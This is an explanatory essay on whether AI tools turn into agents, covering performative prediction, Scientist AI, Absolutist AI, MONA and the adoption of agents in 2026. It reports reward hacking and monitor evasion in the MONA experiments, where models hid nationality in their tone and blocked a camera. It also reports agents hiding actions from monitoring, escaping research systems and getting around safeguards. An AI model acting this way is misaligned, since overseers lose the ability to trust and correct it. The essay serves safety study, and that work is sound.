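How a tool searches matters because users see only the results. Suppose a town council asks a tool how to reduce traffic. The tool compares ten million plans and shows the best ten. One plan in a thousand does serious harm, so a plan picked at random would probably be fine. But if the harmful plans also reduce traffic the most, all ten may be harmful. The councillors will reject an obviously harmful plan, such as closing the hospital, but they may not notice that a new bus timetable would leave the night nurses with no way to get to work.

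Karnofsky is right that a list of plans can't close a hospital. But a person's approval only protects against harms that the person can recognise, which is a serious limit when the plans are too complicated to check. The protection also depends on what training rewards. If engineers score the tool on how much traffic falls after each consultation, training rewards whatever explanation the councillors are most likely to accept, and the explanation becomes a way of influencing them.

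This design slows decisions down. If a person needs a minute to review each suggestion, they can make at most 480 decisions in an eight-hour day, which is enough for a council but too few for a trading firm.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only answers questions, often called an *oracle*, can change the events it forecasts, because people act on forecasts. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. This effect weakens the case that an oracle is safer because it doesn't recommend anything.

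Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. A forecast of 10% would keep depositors calm, and the probability would stay at 10%. A forecast of 99% would alarm them into withdrawing their savings, which would raise the probability to 99%. Both forecasts would be correct once published. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), even a system that does its best to be correct could in effect choose between such predictions.

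Training can determine which forecast the system chooses. Suppose engineers wait until the end of the month and penalise the system by the square of the gap between its forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. If a forecast *p* is correct, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. The forecast that ruins the bank therefore has an expected penalty about a ninth as large, because the failure is easier to predict. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions that changing the world can make questions about it easier, and adds that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions.

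Other forecasts become false because they are announced. If a planner announces that the motorway will be jammed, drivers stay away and it is clear. Announcing that it will be clear also fails, because drivers all go there and jam it.

One remedy, suggested by Bengio and colleagues, is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, for example by assuming that someone deletes its output immediately. It would then give the bank a 10% chance of failing. But its forecasts would be less accurate when people do read them. The planner's prediction of a jam would be correct if nobody heard it, but wrong as soon as drivers did.

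The other remedy is to stop scoring forecasts after publication. A predictor that learns only from a fixed archive can't improve its score by frightening depositors, because nothing they do changes the archive. It may still publish a harmful forecast, but training doesn't reward it for preferring one. This remedy also has a drawback, because the predictor learns from its published mistakes only when engineers train a new version on a larger archive.

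### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In 2019, Drexler proposed that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits. Developing new AI systems would also be a service, so the collection could grow to do nearly everything people wanted without any single agent directing its growth.

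Suppose an engineering firm needs a bridge. One service drafts designs, another simulates storms, another estimates costs, and the firm's engineers choose a design. Training rewards the drafting service when its designs pass the tests, whether or not anyone builds them. Its work ends before the engineers meet, so influencing their choice would not increase its reward.

The weak point is how people connect the services. Suppose one service plans routes, another books tickets and a third makes payments. None of them pursues anything beyond its own task. Now add a short program that gets the next step towards Paris from the planner, passes it to the other two services, checks where the passenger is, and repeats this until she arrives. Together, the four programs would act much like a single agent trying to get her to Paris. Each service is as limited as before, so an inspector who examined them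 one by one would find nothing wrong.

Limited systems might also cooperate in ways nobody planned. Bengio and colleagues think narrow AI agents could be safe if they aren't capable enough for people to lose control of them, but warn that such agents could collude.

Dividing the work among services reduces capability because information gets lost between them. The storm simulator might have data showing that a slightly lower bridge would save a million euros, but the drafting service won't receive that data unless someone has built a way to pass it on. A single system trained on the whole project could make such connections itself.

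### Scientist AI

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues also proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It has two parts. A *world model* produces theories about what caused the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An *inference machine*, a neural network, answers questions by averaging the predictions of these theories.

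Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new drug equally well and are equally simple. Under one, the drug harms 40% of patients, and under the other, it harms nobody. The inference machine should report a 20% risk. An ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory and report no risk.

Separating the world model from the inference machine should also reduce the need for data. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. That network can learn from games that a computer generates from the rules. Similarly, the world model could generate examples for training the inference machine.

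Bengio and colleagues think an AI system needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous in the ways they fear. They expect that removing any one of these would prevent most scenarios in which people lose control, but as a precaution they restrict both the means of acting and the goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, can only output probabilities. Each consistent question has exactly one best answer under its training objective, so a perfectly trained system could not choose answers based on their effects. A real system would only come close, and they consider the remaining errors an important research problem.

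Consistency doesn't push this design towards agency, because the system's probabilities can agree with each other perfectly without it preferring any outcome to another.

#### The safety case

Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. In July 2026, its researchers published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal argument for the safety of the predictor. The paper sets two main requirements for training.

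If someone has written "AI will never surpass humans", the training data should record only that this person wrote it. The system then separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. This is meant to stop the system from imitating the people who wrote its training text, including their goals and lies.

The other requirement is *consequence invariance*, which forbids engineers from rewarding or selecting a predictor based on what happens after they deploy it. They couldn't compare two saved versions by checking which one's published forecasts had turned out better. This rules out the monthly penalty in the bank example. The system may still predict the effects of its own answers. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit.

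Bengio and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the risk:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors that do about equally well on the training objective, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the actual bound depends on the real values of *R* and *C*.

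Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require either many false reassurances that fit together or very large errors, and few predictors would make these by chance. They expect *C* to be small because training receives no signal about consequences. But the theorem assumes a limit on *C* and doesn't prove it. A short program inside the network could produce a thousand coordinated errors as easily as one, and training may favour short programs. Bengio and colleagues consider this possibility, but it would appear in their formula as a large *C*, so the proof doesn't rule it out. Someone would have to find out whether *C* is small in real networks.

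The paper lists requirements for the software that rewrites the training data, but doesn't provide the software. Its proof also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or the safety of agents built on top of one.

#### From predictor to agent

Such an agent would be easy to build. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, and have a simple program carry out each answer. To guard against this, the 2025 paper proposes that a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and block any whose estimated risk of harm is too high.

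The same check could make other agents safer. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates what might go wrong. In this role, Scientist AI is a tool within an agent. It still answers the same kind of question, but other software turns its answer into an action or a refusal.

There is little evidence yet about how capable such a system would be. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the underlying methods only in specialised fields, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The predictor must also sometimes refuse to answer, which makes it less useful. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA would donate computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September, when LawZero still described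 Scientist AI as under development.

### Absolute constraints

Some designs let the system act but don't always let it choose the action with the best outcome. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training agents with duties that no benefit can outweigh, such as a duty not to kill. The agent first compares how seriously each option would be expected to violate its duties, and considers the value of the outcomes only to break ties.

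A driverless car with such a duty would refuse every risk, like a trader that puts the law ahead of any profit, so it could never leave the garage. Barrington therefore rounds the expected violation. If the car rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, a trip with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone counts as zero, so the car may make it. A 1% chance of killing a thousand people is ten expected deaths, which rounding leaves unchanged. A rule that ignored every risk of 1% or less would permit both.

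Barrington shows with an example that such an agent doesn't maximise expected value. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, firing will only frighten her.

If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was next, he would have a duty not to fire. If he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But because he doesn't know, the expected number of killings is 0.01, which rounds to zero, so he should fire for the sake of the other lives. This violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*: if you should do something whether or not an event occurs, you should also do it when you don't know whether the event will occur.

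Shah's recipe still gives Ronnie a utility function, but it is defined over his actions rather than over who survives. The design is therefore best understood as one for which the outcome premise is false.

#### Whether coherence arguments would undo the constraints

Barrington argues that an absolutist agent that gets money-pumped hasn't necessarily done worse by its own standards. It ends up with a worse outcome than it could have had, but it doesn't judge its choices only by their outcomes.

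The other reason is that training need not push an AI towards maximising expected value. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Developers could punish an AI for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. Or they could train one module to propose valuable actions and another to veto any that are too risky. In both cases, an AI that abandoned its duty would receive less reward.

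This is a good reply to the claim that any training must remove such constraints, but it works only if developers can measure risk as well as results. The module that proposes actions might also learn which dangerous actions the other module fails to recognise. Barrington accepts that an absolutist AI will have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, so developers would have to specify those duties precisely.

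Rounding also creates loopholes. An agent could split one certain killing into a hundred actions that each carry a 1% risk. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent's past risks add up. Another problem arises if Ronnie can look into the revolver before deciding. Suppose not firing the loaded chamber would lead to 1,000 deaths. If he looks, he will never fire the loaded chamber, so the expected number of deaths is ten. If he fires without looking, the expected number is 0.01. He would therefore pay to keep the revolver closed, and an AI that followed the same rule might avoid finding out whether its plans were dangerous.

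Duties reduce an agent's capability by whatever it could have achieved by breaking them. Most people would gladly accept the loss from a duty never to commit mass murder, but a long list of broad duties would reduce capability much more.

### Rewarding single steps

Developers could also leave an agent free to act but change how its training accounts for future outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author, tested this as a way to prevent *reward hacking*. An agent reward hacks when it earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Hacks that take several steps are especially hard for people to detect.

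Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for all the reward that follows:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward for this step, *r*₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this with

*r*₁ + *a*₁

where *a*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Training gives it no reason to prepare a hack that pays off later.

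#### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a program and then the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and then for writing a program that passed them. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

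In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the new text whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor, but it still conveyed nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher, whose loan it should approve, more favourably than the identical finances of an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance stayed the same, at about the best level possible without using nationality.

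The last setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. Suppose pushing in one box takes five steps, for a total of 0.95, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes fifteen, for a total of 1.85. An agent that looks far enough ahead will block the camera, as the ordinary agent learned to do. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and no approval.

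The loan experiment also showed how the method can fail. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer to judge each summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in its tone again, because the approval now depended on outcomes, which restored the incentive for the hack.

This is direct evidence against the pressure premise's claim about outcomes, because the same model with the same feedback hacked its reward under one training method but not the other. But the language model tasks had only two steps, and for the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. We can't infer from these experiments how well MONA would work for an agent that spends weeks on a project.

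MONA also can't stop a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Rewarding single steps in training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either, since a model may have learned long-term aims elsewhere.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies its overseer can't appreciate. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because people can still detect most reward hacking in other ways.

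### Signs that a design has changed

Some of these designs deny the same premise, but each can fail in its own way.

| Design | Premise it mainly denies | What would show that it has become an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | Scope | Software carries out the top suggestion, or users approve it without reading |
| Prediction system | Outcome | It prefers forecasts that make events easier to predict |
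| Comprehensive AI services | Scope | A program directs the services towards a goal that outlasts their tasks |
| Scientist AI | Outcome and pressure | Software acts on its answers and feeds the results back, or its errors all favour one outcome |
| Absolutist AI | Outcome | It is one already; the constraint is failing if it avoids information or splits up risks |
| MONA | Pressure | It is one already; the limit is failing if early steps prepare later gains that the overseer didn't foresee |

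An inspector can read the code around a tool to find out whether a program carries out its suggestions. A forecaster's bias toward predictable events is harder to detect, because its forecasts come true. The inspector would have to collect many cases like the bank example, in which either of two forecasts would have been correct, and check whether the system keeps choosing the one with the more certain result.

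## Judging whether agents would displace tools

A route planner with no faults could still lose its customers to driverless cars. According to the displacement premise, agents will displace tools in general, because developers won't build tools, because tools can't do the work, or because agents overtake them. Any of these could happen to a tool with perfectly consistent preferences, so the evidence has to come from economics and engineering.

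### Acting without waiting for people

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a detailed case for the premise. It argues that agents have two advantages over tools. They can act without waiting for people, and they become more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments.

The argument about waiting uses Amdahl's law from computer engineering. As one part of a process gets faster, the parts that stay slow take up more of the total time. If human review accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed.

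Suppose booking a conference takes 200 steps, such as comparing hotels and filling in forms, and software does each step in two seconds. An agent finishes in 6 minutes 40 seconds. If a person has to spend a minute approving each step, the job takes 206 minutes 40 seconds, or 31 times as long. If a new model halves the software's time per step, the agent needs 3 minutes 20 seconds and the supervised system needs 203 minutes 20 seconds, or 61 times as long. Human approval therefore slows the job by a larger factor as AI gets faster.

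It also depends on how much people insist on checking.

| What a person checks | Time spent checking | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 200 min | 206 min 40 s |
| Ten steps that spend money | 10 min | 16 min 40 s |
| Only the finished plan, before anyone pays | 5 min | 11 min 40 s |
| Nothing | 0 min | 6 min 40 s |

A buyer who wants to approve only payments loses ten minutes, which most buyers could accept. But the system then takes 190 steps on its own, so it is closer to an agent with a spending limit than to a tool.

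Gwern also doubts that human approval achieves much once the AI is better than the person checking it. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the engine's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. The example understates what people can contribute a little, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. Someone booking a conference may know things that the software doesn't, such as that two of the speakers can't stand each other.

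Finally, people usually want results rather than advice. In Gwern's example, we want to be at our destination without having driven there, rather than to have good directions. YouTube made this kind of switch when it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning.

### Choosing what to learn from

The claim that agents are more intelligent is less obvious. Suppose one of a cable's 1,024 sections is broken, and a technician can test whether a signal reaches the end of any section. A system that picks each test after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining stretch every time and find the break in ten tests, while one that has to list all its tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding it.

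Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. A medical trial can stop early if its designers use the results so far to choose the next step. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

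It also leaves out the risks a buyer has to consider. An agent can be left idle, but that doesn't make it as safe as a tool that can't act on its own.

A reader who works in high-frequency trading objected that picking training examples is a long way from full autonomy. This seems right. The system that finds the broken cable chooses its own tests, but its only goal may be to locate the break, and all it can do is request another test. Drexler's services and Scientist AI could make choices like these and remain tools. Another reader argued that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, which doesn't require agency. Gwern partly agrees, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

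So a tool will be weaker than an agent if it isn't allowed to choose anything, but not necessarily if it is allowed to choose its own computation and tests. The argument that agents would displace tools is strongest for work in which the system can only learn by acting on the wider world, such as negotiating or running a company.

### Shah on what people will build

Shah took up the same question in 2019, shortly after arguing that coherence doesn't force a system to have goals. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems by default, because people have goals and it is easy to phrase what they want from AI as a goal. Strictly, though, this only shows that a person and an AI together will pursue the goal. A manager could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah didn't claim this would be safe, since a very powerful system could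 do a lot of harm in a day.

He gave more weight to the argument that pursuing goals, as AlphaGo did, is one of the few known ways to outperform people than to the fact that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed. Humans are one example, or one of a few if we include octopuses and other clever animals, and evolution produced all of them by a blind search that developers don't have to copy.

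People also say that goals make a system predictable. For example, you can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess even though you can't predict his moves. Shah found this a strange reason to build a system with goals if you expect those goals to lead to disaster.

His view of reinforcement learning is out of date. He noted that such systems mostly repeated what had worked before, and that training an AI chief executive this way would mean letting it run companies over and over until it learned. He expected developers to need some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. Developers now start with a model that has learned from human text, then reward it on tasks much shorter than running a company. Judging by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this method can produce quite goal-directed systems.

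If agency comes from what people choose to build, as Shah thought, researchers can look for designs that do the same work without agency, and can try to persuade developers not to build agents. But some reasons for building agents would still hold. One commenter pointed out that rival groups might jointly build an agent because they could all verify its goals, and might trust it more than an AI that one of them controlled.

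### From predictor to agent

The same kind of short program that could turn Drexler's services or Scientist AI into an agent can also turn a language model into one. The developer gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a search engine and a payment system. The program records the result of each step, and the model reads this record before suggesting the next step. In 2020, users took only a few weeks to connect GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it run on its own.

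A tool might even recommend that its owner use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan for using its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the owner has. A council that asks how to reduce traffic might therefore be advised to let the tool run the traffic lights. The council can reject this advice or forbid such plans, but the advice may well be correct, which makes it hard to keep refusing.

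Whether the resulting agent has goals of its own is a separate question. Shah discussed it in the comments on his 2019 post, using the example of an assistant that learns by imitating its user. If the user switches goals and the assistant switches too, Shah would say the assistant was directed at whatever the user wanted, not at the first goal itself. Such an assistant would also have less reason to protect itself, because it could be unsure whether the user wanted that. Another commenter asked what would make the assistant switch, since a network that had finished training while its user pursued one goal would probably keep pursuing that goal. Shah agreed, but he had been imagining a system that keeps learning from its user.

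When a language model runs in a loop, the goal is written in the instruction. If the user changes "Paris" to "Brussels" halfway and the system books a train to Brussels, reaching Paris was the user's goal. To find the system's own goals, a tester would look for behaviour that stays the same whatever the instruction says. If the system tries to find out how its work will be scored whether it is asked to book a train to Paris, a train to Brussels or a dentist appointment, training has probably given it that aim. The July 2026 agents' interest in their scorer looks like an aim of this kind, although they were all working on the same sort of task.

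### How far firms have adopted agents

A buyer has good reasons to want something more limited than an agent. If a firm's booking system can only do a few things, the firm can test all of them and knows who approved each payment. If an agent books 40 rooms in the wrong city, somebody has to work out whether the firm, its supplier or the AI developer pays. Jeetu Patel, president of the technology company Cisco, thinks it is unresolved who is responsible for an agent's actions, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

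Surveys from the second half of 2026 show firms adopting agents while withholding permissions from them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Software is ahead of most other work, with 31% of the larger organisations scaling up coding agents.

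In a November study of large American companies, the research firm PYMNTS found that 89% used agentic AI. But 78% would only let agents read company directories, and just 20% would let them complete tasks, even with approval. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that only 10% of the executives' organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's agreement. When choosing AI products, these executives cared more about security, risk management and governance than about cost or speed.

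Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a much higher figure for autonomy. In August, 56% of respondents let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. This figure doesn't contradict the others, because the survey covered only organisations that already deploy autonomous agents and counted plans as well as current practice. The figure had been 75% in July. News of the Hugging Face attack came out between the two surveys and may have frightened some firms, but two surveys a month apart can't show why the number fell.

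Most of the firms that PYMNTS studied have bought something sold as an agent and use it almost like a search engine, which doesn't fit a simple story in which agents displace tools. But if agents prove reliable, firms could quickly lift the limits on what agents can do, because changing an agent's permissions takes an afternoon, whereas a system built only to search would need replacing.

### How developers responded to failures

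Developers have stronger commercial reasons to build agents than most firms have to use them freely. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, says that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The failures of 2026 tested those reasons.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running research-cluster jobs in which its frontier models could execute code. In August, it said its new security standards caused great cost and delay. On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. This in effect briefly turned its best agents back into systems that could only produce text.

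OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it let teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. In the following weeks, METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked this.

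OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet, but it still trains them to be agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages because it wants to sell agents that browse and use apps for their owners. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October Anthropic similarly restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude models had got around safeguards, and began removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for evading restrictions on their tools.

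OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said the company was also holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So a leading developer will accept delays and stricter limits after serious failures. Neither company responded by giving up agents in favour of tools, even in the year when the argument for doing so was easiest to make. This is good evidence for the form of the displacement premise in which tools are "not what developers will choose", at least under 2026's laws and competition.

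### What would keep tools in use

People will keep approving an agent's steps where approval costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose checking each step takes one euro of a reviewer's time, and one step in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. If the reviewer catches every mistake, checking all the steps pays for itself when a mistake costs more than 1,000 euros. If she catches half, a mistake has to cost more than 2,000 euros. Now suppose a better model makes a serious mistake only once in 100,000 steps. Even a perfect reviewer is then worth paying only if a mistake costs more than 100,000 euros. On cost alone, we should expect people to keep approving surgery and large payments, and to stop approving hotel bookings.

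That calculation counts only the losses the firm pays for. When an agent damages someone else's servers, the firm that runs it may lose very little unless a court makes it pay. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". If courts make developers and their customers pay for such damage, limited systems will become cheaper by comparison.

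A law requiring AI systems to be tools would have to cover both the model and the program around it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers connect to it and refuse some connections, but it can't do this when people download the model and run it themselves.

Competition is harder to deal with, because a developer that sells only tools can lose customers to one that sells agents. Suppose two companies earn 10 million euros each from tools. If only one switches to agents, it earns 15 million and the other earns 4 million. If both switch, they earn 8 million each. Each company earns more by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and earn less than if neither had. A fine of 6 million euros for selling agents would remove this incentive. A company that switched alone would then earn 9 million, less than the 10 million it would earn by keeping to tools,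 and one that followed a rival would earn 2 million rather than the 4 million it would earn by not following.

OpenAI has complained of roughly this problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It therefore proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, but left open who would enforce them. Because these limits would apply to capability, they would allow a very capable agent just below the limit, so the proposal would do little for tools even if every laboratory signed it.

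Companies that agreed to build only tools would also need a way to check on each other. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from within. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Checking a tools-only agreement would require much deeper access, because inspectors would be looking for a short program that a company could secretly run on its own servers.
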